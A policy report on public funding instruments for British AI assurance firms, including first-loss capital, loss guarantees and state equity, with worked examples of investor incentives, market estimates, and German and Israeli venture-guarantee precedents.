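# Public funding for AI safety and assurance firms, and its effect on investors' incentives

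## What assurance firms do and how public money can reach them

AI assurance means checking how an AI system behaves and reporting the results to people who must decide whether to trust it. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that covers whether the system does what its makers promise and nothing it should not do, whether it fits the values of the organisation that deploys it, and whether it complies with the law. An assurance firm is a company or non-profit that tests, audits or certifies AI systems, or sells tools for doing so. Its work is third-party assurance when it neither built nor deploys the system.

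The British government wants more third-party assurance than the market now supplies. Many firms that could provide it are pre-revenue, with few or no paying customers, and depend on outside money. A government can supply part of that money in several ways, and the method determines who bears the loss if a firm fails and who profits if it succeeds.

### What the firms sell and who buys it

The simplest product is an evaluation, in which the assessor runs the system on a chosen set of tasks and measures the results. For example, British police went to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute, for independent tests of the accuracy and bias of live facial recognition, and NPL brought in a private company as a subcontractor.

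An audit goes further and examines how a developer trained and manages the system, so it depends on information that the developer may not want to share. Certification produces a formal statement that a system, process or person meets a set standard. Buyers cannot yet rely on it much. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), found that none of the existing certificates of skill in AI assurance came from a body accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. It also cited an estimate that up to 38% of AI governance tools may rely on metrics that could cause harm.

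Other firms sell software. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024) sorts the technology into five areas: auditing tools, security for AI systems, risk management tools, ways of marking AI-generated content and AI agents, and techniques for alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Its British examples include Mindgard, Advai, Holistic AI and Aligned AI. Alignment research is probably the hardest of these to sell, because it often produces methods that only a handful of AI developers could use.

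Specialist assurance firms compete with large professional-services companies and with AI developers that check their own products. DSIT estimated the whole British market at about £1bn in 2024 and noted that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of it.

Assurance firms sell to organisations that use AI and to those that develop it. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, points out in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that most organisations buy AI rather than build it, and it sees procurement teams starting to write AI governance into contracts. Gryphon Scientific worked with two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, on red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

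Public bodies in defence and security buy outside assurance because they lack skilled staff, want an independent test or hope to pay less. Karner and colleagues held 15 interviews with government representatives and industry providers and found real demand that new firms struggle to reach. One intelligence organisation does nearly all its assurance in-house and buys external tools only for some specialist tests. Police forces cannot describe sensitive operations to the whole market, so they tend to return to the same few companies that already have clearance.

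### Non-profit evaluators and venture-backed companies

A non-profit evaluator has no owners who can take out its profits. It is funded by donations, grants and fees, and it can run tests that no customer would pay for, as long as a donor will. Because it has no shares to sell, it cannot raise money the way young companies usually do before they have sales, and its size depends on what its funders will give each year.

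A company can raise money by selling shares. AIUC, which takes an insurance-based approach to AI safety, raised $15 million in initial funding, Upstarts Media reported. That is roughly as much as the British government's entire fund for innovation in AI assurance. The Safe AI Fund, run by Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up programme Y Combinator, invests smaller amounts. McKay reports in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups* that it starts with $100,000 under a "simple agreement for future equity", in which the investor pays now and receives shares at a later funding round.

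Investors of this kind also advise founders on both sales and safety. In *Accelerating Safely*, Ralston promises weekly sessions to help founders raise seed capital and work out how to make something their customers want.

### How a venture fund works

A venture fund pools money from outside investors, such as pension funds, universities and wealthy families, and uses it to buy shares in young companies. A small team of managers chooses the companies, often sits on their boards, and decides when to sell the shares. The managers typically charge a yearly fee of about 2% of the fund and take about 20% of the profits, known as carried interest. On a £100m fund, the fee is £2m a year, or £20m over ten years, though many managers lower it once they stop making new investments.

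A venture fund usually lasts ten years. Its managers make most of their first investments in the early years, then support the companies they back and look for exits, the sales or stock-market listings that turn shares into cash. Deloitte's purchase of Gryphon Scientific was one such sale. Companies raise money in rounds, each at a new price, starting with a seed round and continuing through Series A, Series B and so on. The Federation of American Scientists' *Creating a National DeepTech Capital Fund* (2021) placed the most urgent funding gap for science-based companies between government grants and their first private rounds, of about $1 million to $20 million. It proposed a public fund that would invest both in companies and in the venture firms that fund them.

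Most young companies return little, so a fund relies on a few large successes to make up for the rest. Suppose a fund pays £2m for 20% of a testing firm. To make ten times its money, it needs a buyer to pay £100m for the whole firm, or more if later funding rounds have reduced its share. A firm that earns a modest, steady profit and has no prospect of a sale is worth little to such a fund, however good its tests are.

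To see how public money affects these calculations, consider a fund that invests £100m in assurance firms. When the fund winds up, its shares in those firms are equally likely to be worth £50m, £100m or £250m. Ignoring fees and carried interest, if investors share the proceeds pro rata (in proportion to what each put in), they all get the same multiple. An investor's multiple is the amount they get back divided by the amount they put in.

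| End value of the fund | Multiple for every investor | Returned to an investor who put in £20m |
|---|---|---|
| £50m | 0.5 | £10m |
| £100m | 1.0 | £20m |
| £250m | 2.5 | £50m |
| Average, £133.3m | 1.33 | £26.7m |

If the money stays in the fund for six years on average, an average multiple of 1.33 works out at 4.9% a year, which is a low return given a one-in-three chance of losing half the money.

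Carried interest would further reduce investors' returns, but only in the best outcome. Managers with a 20% share would collect £30m of the £150m profit, and the investors' multiple would fall from 2.5 to 2.2. The managers would collect nothing at £50m or £100m, so their carried interest gives them no reason to prefer getting all the money back to losing half of it.

For any given end value, a contract that gives private investors more than their pro rata share of the £250m must give the state less. Public money can raise the total only by changing behaviour. It may attract investment that would not otherwise have been made, which economists call additionality, or lead managers to pick different firms. It can also reduce the total through moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else bears part of the loss.

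### The instruments

First-loss capital absorbs a fund's losses, up to its own amount, before other investors lose anything. A loss guarantee is a promise to repay investors a set share of their losses. A leveraged fund combines private money with public money whose return is fixed or capped, so most of the gains go to the private investors. State equity means the government buys shares itself. A pull payment, such as a prize, a milestone payment or a promised purchase, is public money paid only when someone delivers a stated result. The table gives the usual form of each, but individual contracts vary.

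| Instrument | Who loses first | Who keeps the gains | When the money arrives | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-loss capital | The state, up to the amount it put in | All investors, on the split in the contract | When the fund invests | Shares and some control |
| Loss guarantee | Investors, who then recover a set share from the state | Private investors, less any charge for the guarantee | Private money at investment, public money only after a loss | Shares and some control |
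| Leveraged fund | Private investors if the contract repays the state first, otherwise both together | Mostly private investors | When the fund invests | Shares and some control |
| State equity | All shareholders pro rata, if they hold the same class of share | All shareholders pro rata | At investment | Shares, and sometimes a first option for the state on later rounds |
| Grant | The state, which does not get the money back | The firm and any owners | Before or during the work | Freedom over how to spend the money |
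| Public laboratory | The state, which pays the running costs | Firms that use its methods and facilities | As help or services, seldom as cash | Some time, and perhaps some secrecy about its methods |
| Pull payment | The firm and its backers, who pay for the work until it succeeds | The firm, which usually keeps the product as well | After delivery | The choice of target |

A non-profit cannot take state equity, nor can it sell shares to investors backed by first-loss capital or to a leveraged fund. At most, it could borrow from a lender who holds a guarantee. For a pre-revenue company, the column on timing may matter most, because even a generous pull payment is useless to a firm that will run out of cash before it delivers.

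### Where public money went by December 2026

Britain's largest published award of public money specifically for AI assurance went to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). In September 2025 DSIT announced an £11m AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop new ways of finding and reducing the risks of highly capable AI. A DSIT contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), records a direct award of £10.5m before tax to NPL for a centre that runs from April 2026 to March 2030. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the centre as part of the £11m fund, which would leave about £0.5m for everything else.

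Firms may still benefit. The contract requires the centre to help industry develop and validate assurance products, and NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the programme for an event on 10 November, promised details of future funding. In July, the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, still listed pilot projects and prototypes among the fund's uses. But firms that benefit from the centre will mostly gain expertise and testing methods, at least at first.

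The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, helps in a similar way with Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Inspect could significantly lower costs for new assurance firms if the government keeps supporting it. AISI also leads the Alignment Project, which funds research and has raised over £27m from governments, charities, investors and AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The project's 2025 grants ranged from £50,000 to £1m, and AISI tells applicants that private funders may invest in work with commercial promise.

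State equity is available on a much larger scale, but assurance firms have to compete for it. Sovereign AI, a £500m government venture fund launched in April 2026, buys stakes of £1m to £10m on market terms and lists "Trust, Safety & Assurance" as one of its five priority sectors. According to the law firm Travers Smith, the fund can take a right of first refusal in return for its support, which gives it the first option to invest when the company next raises money. James Wise, the venture capitalist who leads the fund, told Tech.eu that companies "must have the potential to be a huge commercial success" (*Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”*, 2026). A competent testing firm with a small market would struggle to meet that condition.

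The stakes that ministers have publicised are mostly in hardware and science. The UK government named Callosum, an AI infrastructure company, as the first. The Cabinet Office announced a stake in an AI chip startup in August (*Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*, 2026). In November it announced stakes in the drug-design company Potential Sciences (*Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup*) and the chip designer Fractile (*Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*). The closest to an assurance firm is Agon, which is building a virtual battlefield where developers can train and test military AI (*Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence*). Agon raised $70 million in November at a valuation of $450 million. It is at best a partial example of an assurance firm, because it sells tools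 for building these systems as well as testing them.

Two broader sources of public money could also reach assurance firms, though neither is aimed at them. The British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, channels public money through fund managers and lenders, according to the OECD's *British Business Bank (BBB)* (2026). HM Treasury has opened a procurement scheme, described in *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026), that can pay start-ups in advance and lets them keep their intellectual property. Advance payment eases the cash problem that a pure pull payment leaves in place, but the scheme's stated targets are areas such as health-service productivity and cyber security.

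A few searches on 6 December 2026, mostly of British sources, found no first-loss or leveraged fund dedicated to AI assurance. They did not cover schemes in the United States, the European Union or Asia, where such funds may exist. In Britain, at least, the instruments that most change private investors' odds seem to be untried in this field, and evidence about their effects has to come from funds that invest in other kinds of young company.

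## The argument that private investors will underfund safety work

A government has good reason to share investors' losses only if investors would otherwise put too little money into assurance. People who expect that shortfall argue that much of the benefit of safety work goes to people who do not pay for it, that demand depends on rules governments have not yet written, and that good firms cannot charge more because buyers cannot tell good assurance from bad. They also have to show that public money would add to private investment rather than replace it.

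The argument has some official backing. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, a Frontier Economics study commissioned by DSIT, identifies four barriers. They are information asymmetries (one side of a sale knows more than the other), positive externalities (benefits to people outside the sale), uncertainty about the AI market, and coordination failure (each party waits for the others to move). Frontier drew these partly from economic theory, so they are more reasons to expect underinvestment than measurements of it.

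### Benefits that go to people who do not pay

Suppose a test of a hospital's diagnostic system costs £200,000. It would save the hospital £120,000 in compensation and repeated work, and save patients and other users of the same system £400,000. The total benefit is £520,000, but the hospital will not buy a test that costs it £80,000 more than it saves. An investor considering backing the testing firm can count only what hospitals will pay.

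This gap grows as the harm spreads beyond the buyer. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) accepts that companies fix failures that lose them customers or expose them to lawsuits, such as a chatbot that gives bad service or a self-driving car that crashes. But Kraprayoon expects them to neglect costly research into capabilities that emerge unexpectedly in larger models, because it earns little in the near term. Kraprayoon also expects too little work on protecting AI infrastructure against hostile states, because it probably takes years, and on preventing failures that arise when many AI agents interact, because nobody is clearly liable for them.

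Insurers could shift some of these costs back to the companies that cause them. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, treat unmeasured AI risk and unpriced harm to outsiders as a market failure, but they want market mechanisms to play a key part in correcting it. The insurance start-up AIUC is trying one such mechanism, offering a safety standard, audits against it and liability cover priced according to how safe the agent is (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). If an insurer cut the hospital's premium by £100,000 for using a tested system, the test would be worth £220,000 to the hospital, which would then buy it.

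But an insurer prices only the claims it expects to pay. Goldman's examples are an agent that leaks customers' data and one that misquotes tax information, and in both cases the victim has someone to sue. Insurance does much less about harm that nobody can trace to a policyholder. Insurance may not yet put much pressure on ordinary buyers either. *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), from the chartered accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports that a lack of assurance did not yet stop a firm from getting insured. So the argument that safety work has benefits nobody pays for is strong for widespread or untraceable harm and weak for everyday product failures.

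### Demand that depends on unwritten rules

A firm that builds a tool for checking compliance needs to know what its customers will have to comply with. The economic analysis in DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) pointed to uncertainty about how Britain would apply its rules and how they would fit with foreign ones, notably the EU's AI Act. In a survey for the same study, 43% of firms felt they had limited understanding of both Britain's approach and other countries' approaches. ICAEW found that assurers themselves were unsure what to assure against.

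Uncertainty about regulation can delay investment even when investing now would be profitable on average. Suppose a testing tool costs £5m to develop. It will be worth £12m if the government makes such tests compulsory and £1m if it does not, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Investing now brings an average gain of £1.5m. An investor who can wait for the decision without losing anything will invest only if the tests become compulsory, gaining £7m half the time and nothing otherwise. Waiting therefore brings a higher average gain of £3.5m.

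If the state promised to cover half the loss, the average gain from investing now would rise to £2.5m, which is still less than the gain from waiting. Only full cover would make the two equal. Real investors may need less cover, because a rival could take the market while they wait. Still, the government could end the delay without any public investment by deciding on the rule. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways proposed both a three-year roadmap towards mandatory standards and public money for new assurance technology.

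Some buyers want assurance regardless of what the law requires. DSIT's 2024 analysis found that most users sought it to protect their reputations. In defence and security, Karner and colleagues attribute demand to policy requirements, the risk of very costly errors, and the need to check AI suppliers' claims about their products. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes current assurance work as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports that the institute expected legal compliance to fade as a motive and saw reputation, customer trust and signals to investors as possible substitutes.

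A company worried about its reputation will pay for safety work that prevents visible embarrassment, and DSIT found that deploying firms and the public focused on a limited range of risks. Mandatory rules could create demand for work on other risks.

### Buyers who cannot judge quality

Suppose a thorough audit costs a firm £80,000 and is worth £100,000 to the buyer, while a superficial one costs £20,000 and is worth £30,000. If buyers cannot tell which they are getting and think each is equally likely, they will pay at most £65,000. Thorough auditors lose £15,000 on every job at that price, so they leave the market or switch to superficial audits. Buyers learn to expect superficial work and pay at most £30,000. Nobody sells thorough audits, even though buyers would pay more than the cost of one if they could identify it.

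British buyers seem poorly placed to judge the quality of AI assurance. DSIT's 2024 analysis found no system for checking that the assurance tools on sale work. In its survey, 98% of businesses knew of risk assessments, but only 35% knew of red teaming. Members of the public in its focus groups relied on shortcuts such as familiar brands, word of mouth and quality marks. If business buyers do the same, large professional-services companies will have an advantage over new specialists, even where the specialists do better testing.

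An AI developer that pays for repeated tests can judge their quality by comparing the results with what it later learns about its own model. An assurer can also sell insurance alongside its audits, as AIUC does, so that a bad audit may cost it money. But these remedies mostly suit large customers and harms that show up quickly.

The difficulty of judging quality is also a weak argument for giving assurance firms more capital, since investors and officials face the same difficulty. In its 2025 roadmap, DSIT considered certifying professionals, certifying assurance processes and accrediting firms. It chose to start with professionals, by convening a group to write a code of ethics and a skills framework, because it thought the market too immature for the other two. Quality marks can also shut out small firms. DSIT cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security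 certification, in which approval took six months to a year on average and many firms stayed out because of the cost. A grant towards certification might therefore help a good small firm more than an investment would.

### Whether public money adds anything

Additionality is the investment or work that happens only because of the public money. Suppose a testing firm needs £5m, and private investors would have supplied all of it. If the state puts in £2m and investors put in the other £3m, the firm has what it would have had anyway, and additionality is zero. If nobody would have invested without the state, the whole £5m is additional.

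Suppose a programme makes ten such deals. Officials can report that £20m of public money brought in £30m of private money. But if six of the ten firms would have raised their £5m anyway, the programme added only £20m of investment, the same as the state spent. Officials cannot observe what would have happened without the deals, and firms and fund managers have an incentive to say they needed the help. Evidence on whether grants draw in private money comes mainly from other industries.

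More investment may not buy more work, either. Assurance firms told DSIT that they struggled to attract and keep people with the right skills, and small firms found it hardest. If the number of capable testers barely changes in the short run, a subsidised firm can grow mainly by hiring from its competitors at higher pay. Over several years, the higher pay might draw people from cyber security or data science, which would weaken this objection.

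### Estimates of the market

DSIT's roadmap gives two counts of British assurance firms: 524 companies operating in the market, in the minister's foreword, and 161 "UK-based assurance firms", in the introduction. DSIT attributes the second figure to its November 2024 analysis, which divides the 524 into 84 specialised assurance companies, 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 organisations that adopt AI and assure it in-house. No combination of those groups adds up to 161, and DSIT does not explain the difference. The wording suggests that 524 covers every firm supplying assurance in Britain and 161 only those based there, but this is a guess.

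The 524 firms added about £1.01bn to the economy in 2024, measured as gross value added (the value of what firms produce minus what they buy from others). The 84 specialists, most of them very small, accounted for £0.36bn of this. They are the most likely candidates for a fund dedicated to assurance, so the relevant market is closer to a third of the total. That market has grown fast, as an earlier government study found only 17 specialists.

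Frontier projected a market of £6.53bn by 2035 if past growth continues, even with many of the present barriers in place. This implies growth of about 18% a year. The £18.8bn in DSIT's roadmap would require about 30% a year and depends on Britain overcoming the barriers to widespread use of AI. Ministers described that figure inconsistently, as "over £18.8 billion" in the foreword and "as much as £18.8 billion" in a statement on the same day, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025).

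The most striking forecast, a world market of $276bn by 2030, comes from the investment firm Juniper Ventures. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways used it to suggest that British companies could be earning almost $24bn a year by then. Juniper estimated the market at $1.6bn in 2023, so it would have to more than double every year for seven years. Juniper gains if other people believe the forecast, because it invests only in AI assurance, according to DNV, an assurance company that has put $2.5m into Juniper's second fund.

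Forecasts for narrower markets are far lower. Gartner (2026), a research company, expects spending on securing AI to reach almost $4.8bn in 2027 and almost $7.7bn in 2028. ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030* reports that Dell'Oro Group expects a similar sum two years later. These numbers do not refute the $276bn, because security is only one part of assurance and Juniper's category includes technologies that do not exist yet, but they do show how much of that figure depends on products that nobody has sold.

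A forecast of very rapid growth is also hard to reconcile with the case for subsidy. If investors believed that the market would grow more than a hundredfold in seven years, they would have little need for the state to share their losses. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways argue in part that intervention would give Britain an early lead. This argument concerns where the industry is based, and it could hold even if the world had enough assurance firms.

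### The barriers that studies name

DSIT's roadmap names four barriers to a good third-party assurance market: quality, skills, access to information and innovation. Lack of capital is not listed separately, but under innovation DSIT says that new methods need funding and that market incentives to invest are "currently weak".

Money would help with some of the four problems more than others. It can pay for training, certification and research. It is much less useful for the information problem that DSIT describes, in which a developer refuses to show an assessor its training data for fear of losing commercial secrets. Without access to the system, a well-funded firm can test little more than a poorly funded one.

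Writing for the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways name three challenges for firms: uncertain future regulation, not knowing which assurance products customers will find most useful, and risky research combined with weak demand. These come closer to explaining why an investor might hold back, but all three concern customers more than the supply of capital. First-loss capital or a guarantee would pay investors to accept the risks without making a sale more likely.

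Other official evidence is mixed. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* lists access to investment as a barrier to growth for AI firms in general, as earlier editions did. But DSIT's 2024 analysis lists high levels of venture capital as one of Britain's strengths in assurance. DSIT also promised there to explore capital investment or more grants as ways to grow the AI safety market. Its roadmap, published ten months later, included the £11m innovation fund but no scheme for investing in firms.

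### What private investors have paid for

Several assurance firms raised money in 2025 and 2026, and most sell to businesses that stand to lose money when AI goes wrong. AIUC wants to insure companies that sell or use AI agents. Disseqt AI, a Dublin firm, tests companies' AI systems before launch and then monitors them, with a focus on banks and insurers, according to CiOL's *Disseqt AI Raises $8 Million to Secure Enterprise AI Agents*. AI Score, a London firm, tracks how an organisation uses AI, Tech.eu reported. HelmGuard automates risk checks for regulated industries and plans to evaluate agents while they run, according to Tech.eu's *HelmGuard raises $7.3M to move compliance beyond paperwork* (2026).

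Two larger rounds went to more technical work. Vals tests AI models on practical tasks in fields such as law and finance, and Inc. Russia reported that the models' developers pay for the tests. TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* covers a start-up that uses AI to help prove mathematically that software behaves safely.

| What the firm sells | Firm | Money raised | Date |
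|---|---|---|---|
| Standards, audits and insurance for AI agents | AIUC | $15m | July 2025 |
| Testing and monitoring of companies' AI systems | Disseqt AI | $8m | 2026 |
| Monitoring and control of AI use | AI Score | $5.4m | September 2026 |
| Compliance checks, with agent monitoring planned | HelmGuard | $7.3m | September 2026 |
| Evaluation of AI models | Vals | $40m | September 2026 |
| Proofs that code is safe | &Truth | $70m | 2026 |

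The six rounds come to about $146m, roughly ten times the British innovation fund. They show that investors will back assurance firms without special public terms, at least where customers have an obvious reason to buy. Vals increased its revenue eightfold compared with 2025 and tripled its staff to 25 in under a year. Juniper has raised money for a second fund devoted to assurance.

Funding announcements like these cover only firms that raised money, so they cannot show how many good firms investors turned down. Some of the money is also public. Enterprise Ireland, a state agency, joined Disseqt's round, and it is unclear from the announcement whether the other investors would have gone ahead without the agency.

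Some private investment does reach work with wider benefits. Vals also tests models on biosecurity, cyber security and the laws of war, which matter to many people besides the developer that pays. But developers use the results to improve their models, so they have most reason to buy tests that expose weaknesses they want to fix. &Truth is a public benefit company, legally committed to a social purpose as well as profit, and it plans to release open-source work.

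None of the six firms mainly sells alignment methods, protection of AI infrastructure against hostile states or ways to prevent failures among many interacting agents. Kraprayoon lists the last two areas among those that companies are likely to neglect. Six firms are too few to prove that investors avoid these areas, but the pattern fits the claim about unpaid benefits. Better terms for venture investors would not directly help the universities and non-profits that do some of this work.

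## First-loss capital and loss guarantees

A government can encourage private investors to back more assurance firms by bearing part of the investors' losses, either by putting first-loss capital into a fund or by giving them a loss guarantee. In both cases, investors keep their full share of any gains. But the two instruments cost the state different amounts and have different effects on how carefully people run the fund.

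### What counts as first-loss capital or a guarantee

In a fund with first-loss capital, private investors recover what they put in before the state receives anything. Contracts often call the state's money "subordinated" or "junior" and the private money "senior".

Under a loss guarantee, private investors supply all the money and the state pays only after a loss. Pro rata co-investment provides neither first-loss capital nor a guarantee.

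A loan guarantee protects lenders rather than shareholders. Lenders earn only the agreed interest, so they have little to gain if a borrower takes a big risk and succeeds, whereas shareholders might gain a great deal. Few pre-revenue firms could use a loan guarantee, because lenders want to see income that will cover the repayments.

Under a state indemnity for harm caused by AI, the state promises to compensate people whom an AI system injures, which protects the developer from their claims. Unlike a loss guarantee, it would pay nothing to an investor in a testing firm that runs out of money. It could even reduce the firm's sales, since developers who do not pay for accidents have less reason to pay for tests. Charging developers more to cover riskier systems would reduce that problem.

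### First-loss capital in the example fund

The shares held by the £100m fund in the earlier example are equally likely to end up worth £50m, £100m or £250m. Suppose that £80m of the fund is private money, £20m is public first-loss capital, and everyone shares profits pro rata. If the fund ends at £50m, private investors get all of it. Their multiple is 0.63, compared with 0.5 if losses were also shared pro rata, and the state loses its whole £20m. At £250m, private investors get £200m, and their multiple is 2.5, as before.

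The private investors' average multiple rises from 1.33 to 1.38, or from 4.9% to 5.5% a year over six years. The state gets back £23.3m on average, £3.3m less than it would as an ordinary investor. The subsidy and its effect are both modest because a £50m loss is much bigger than the £20m the state put in.

The effect on behaviour is largest when the fund is worth between £80m and £100m, because private investors get exactly £80m anywhere in that range and gain nothing from a better result within it. Suppose the managers could sell the fund's shares for £90m today, or wait, with a three-in-four chance that the shares fall to £80m and a one-in-four chance that they rise to £115m. Waiting lowers the fund's expected value to £88.75m, but it raises private investors' expected payout from £80m to £83m and reduces the state's from £10m to £5.75m.

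The managers would also prefer to wait, because they earn carried interest only on profits. Investors would have a reason to object if they bore their share of a fall to £80m, but first-loss capital removes that reason.

Below £80m, private investors receive all of any extra pound, compared with 80p under pro rata sharing. First-loss capital therefore gives them a stronger reason to limit large losses, though it makes them indifferent to small ones.

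### Guarantees and moral hazard

Suppose instead that private investors supply the whole £100m and the state guarantees 75% of their losses. If the fund ends at £50m, the state pays £37.5m and investors finish with £87.5m. On average, investors get back 1.46 times their money, equivalent to 6.5% a year. The state pays £12.5m on average and has no share in the gains.

Each extra pound that investors recover from a losing fund reduces the state's payment by 75p, so they keep only 25p of it. Suppose they could spend £1m of their own money on finding a buyer for a failing firm, which would raise the fund's value from £50m to £53m. Without a guarantee, they would make a net gain of £2m. With one, they would keep only £0.75m of the increase, a net loss of £0.25m. They would therefore let the firm fail, and the state would pay £2.25m more than if they had found a buyer.

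A guarantee also encourages gambling. Suppose the managers could exchange a sure £100m for an even chance of £40m or £140m. The gamble would lose the fund £10m on average. But investors with the guarantee would get £85m or £140m, an average of £112.5m, while the state would pay £22.5m on average. Private investors protected by £20m of first-loss capital would refuse the same gamble, because they would get £76m on average instead of a sure £80m.

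Some guarantees promise a minimum repayment instead, such as 70% of the original investment. Investors then bear the first £30m of losses on a £100m fund, and the state bears the rest. This is the reverse of first-loss capital, and it leaves investors with no financial stake in the fund's value once it falls below £70m.

| Terms | Multiple if the fund ends at £50m | Average multiple | Private share of an extra £1 at £50m | Private share of an extra £1 at £90m | Average cost to the state, compared with investing pro rata or not at all |
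|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata, £80m private and £20m public | 0.50 | 1.33 | 80p | 80p | None |
| First-loss capital, £80m private and £20m public | 0.63 | 1.38 | £1 | Nothing | £3.3m |
| Guarantee of 75% of losses, £100m private | 0.88 | 1.46 | 25p | 25p | £12.5m |
| Minimum repayment of 70%, £100m private | 0.70 | 1.40 | Nothing | £1 | £6.7m |

Guarantees are also worth most to investors who choose badly. The 75% guarantee is worth £6.25m on average with a skilled manager who has a one-in-six chance of ending at £50m, and £18.75m with a weak manager who has a one-in-two chance. Officials who cannot judge managers well may therefore attract weak ones.

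### What caps, fees and minimum stakes do

A cap limits the state's total payment. If the 75% guarantee had a cap of £20m, the state would reach it once the fund fell to about £73m. Investors would bear all further losses, so they would again have the full incentive to prevent them. But protection runs out in a disaster, which may be what investors fear most.

The state can charge investors a fee to cover the cost of the guarantee. In the example, a fair fee would be £12.5m, or about 2% of the original investment each year for six years. This would bring the investors' average multiple back to 1.33, so the guarantee would narrow the range of results without raising the average. A flat fee would not fix the moral hazard, since investors would still keep only 25p of each extra pound. A fee that rose with the riskiness of the investments would discourage gambling, if officials could measure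 the risk.

The most direct remedy is to leave investors with a larger share of each loss. With 50% cover instead of 75%, investors would keep £1.5m of the £3m from finding a buyer, which is enough to justify spending £1m. But lower cover also attracts less private money. Reputation also helps, because managers who expect to raise another fund know that investors will look at how the last one did (Gilson 2002, *Engineering a Venture Capital Market*). Reputation matters less to a new manager who may never raise a second fund.

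### Guarantees for venture funds in Germany and Israel

Germany's first venture capital firm, the WFG, began in 1975 with a government loss guarantee. According to Becker and Hellmann (2003), in *The Genesis of Venture Capital*, the government offered to cover up to 75% of the firm's losses to persuade 29 banks to invest. The firm's capital started at DM 10m and later rose to DM 50m.

The WFG lost DM 38.4m over its lifetime, of which the state bore DM 37.7m, or 98%, rather than the promised 75%. Becker and Hellmann do not explain the difference, but the timing may. The guarantee paid out until 1984, after which the WFG made small profits. The totals would roughly match if the state covered 75% of about DM 50m in early losses and the banks received about DM 12m in later profits.

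The WFG's investments returned −25.07% a year, or −11.41% after counting the state's payments. About 70% of its companies caused a partial or total loss, compared with about a third in a typical American portfolio. American venture capital was growing quickly at the time, so a general slump cannot explain the WFG's results.

The WFG also limited investors' gains by letting entrepreneurs buy back its shares at cost plus moderate interest, and six of the 14 with profitable businesses did so. If the example fund had the same guarantee and entrepreneurs could buy back all its shares for £130m, investors would receive between £87.5m and £130m, although the value of the firms ranged from £50m to £250m. Gilson argues that with so little to gain or lose, the banks had no reason to monitor the companies. The WFG held only minority stakes, so it could not replace a failing management team.

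The WFG also worsened its selection of companies by funding only those that could not get money elsewhere, a rule meant to avoid competing with private finance. This left it with companies that other investors had rejected, though such a rule may appeal to officials who care about additionality. Some entrepreneurs used the WFG's approval to raise money from someone else.

The WFG might well have failed even without the guarantee. Becker and Hellmann also blame a shortage of experienced entrepreneurs, and they found that later German funds had similar problems. The government pressed the WFG to choose companies for their technology, while the banks worried about their reputations. The case shows that a guarantee can attract reluctant investors without making them good at investing.

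Israel's Inbal programme, named after the state insurance company that ran it, insured venture funds listed on the Tel Aviv stock exchange. Avnimelech and Teubal's *Evolutionary Venture Capital Policies* (2003) dates the programme to 1992 and says it covered up to 70% of a fund's initial capital. Globes' *Venture Capital and Diversified Funds*, written while the funds were still trading, dates it to 1991 and says investors could recover 80% of their original nominal investment after seven to nine years. Both accounts suggest that Inbal guaranteed a minimum repayment, whereas the German promise was to share every loss.

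The protection was weaker than it sounds if "nominal" means that the state did not adjust for inflation. Israeli prices rose by roughly 10% a year in the early 1990s. At that rate, 80% of an investment repaid eight years later would buy only about 37% of what the original sum bought. Funds paid only 0.2% a year for the guarantee, or £1.6m over eight years on a £100m fund, whereas the 70% minimum in the example costs the state £6.7m on average.

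Four funds joined the programme. Their shares traded at low prices, they raised no more capital, and all of them eventually left. The $7m Poraz fund left in April 1994, and Globes said tight regulation and the charge had put managers off. Avnimelech and Teubal add that the guarantee favoured managers without professional experience and did nothing to attract skilled ones. They contrast the programme with Yozma, launched by Israel a year later, which offered investors larger gains and did much better. The comparison is useful because the two programmes ran in the same country at nearly the same time, but they also differed in legal form, foreign partners and government interference.

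Israel later tried loss protection again. The Jerusalem Post's *Finance Ministry issues tender for four hi tech investment funds* reported a plan for four listed funds with state cover against losses. Even with this protection, only one fund was ready to sell shares by June 2018, and its managers had to cut their fees to reach the minimum size, according to Globes' *Just one gov't backed tech fund set for TASE offering* (2018).

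### The European Investment Fund's capped guarantees

The European Investment Fund (EIF), an EU body that supports finance for small businesses, has widely used first-loss guarantees for loans. Its *Capped Loan Guarantees* (2015) describes two limits. The guarantee rate is the share of each loan's loss that the EIF repays. The cap rate limits its total payment to a percentage of the guaranteed part of all the loans.

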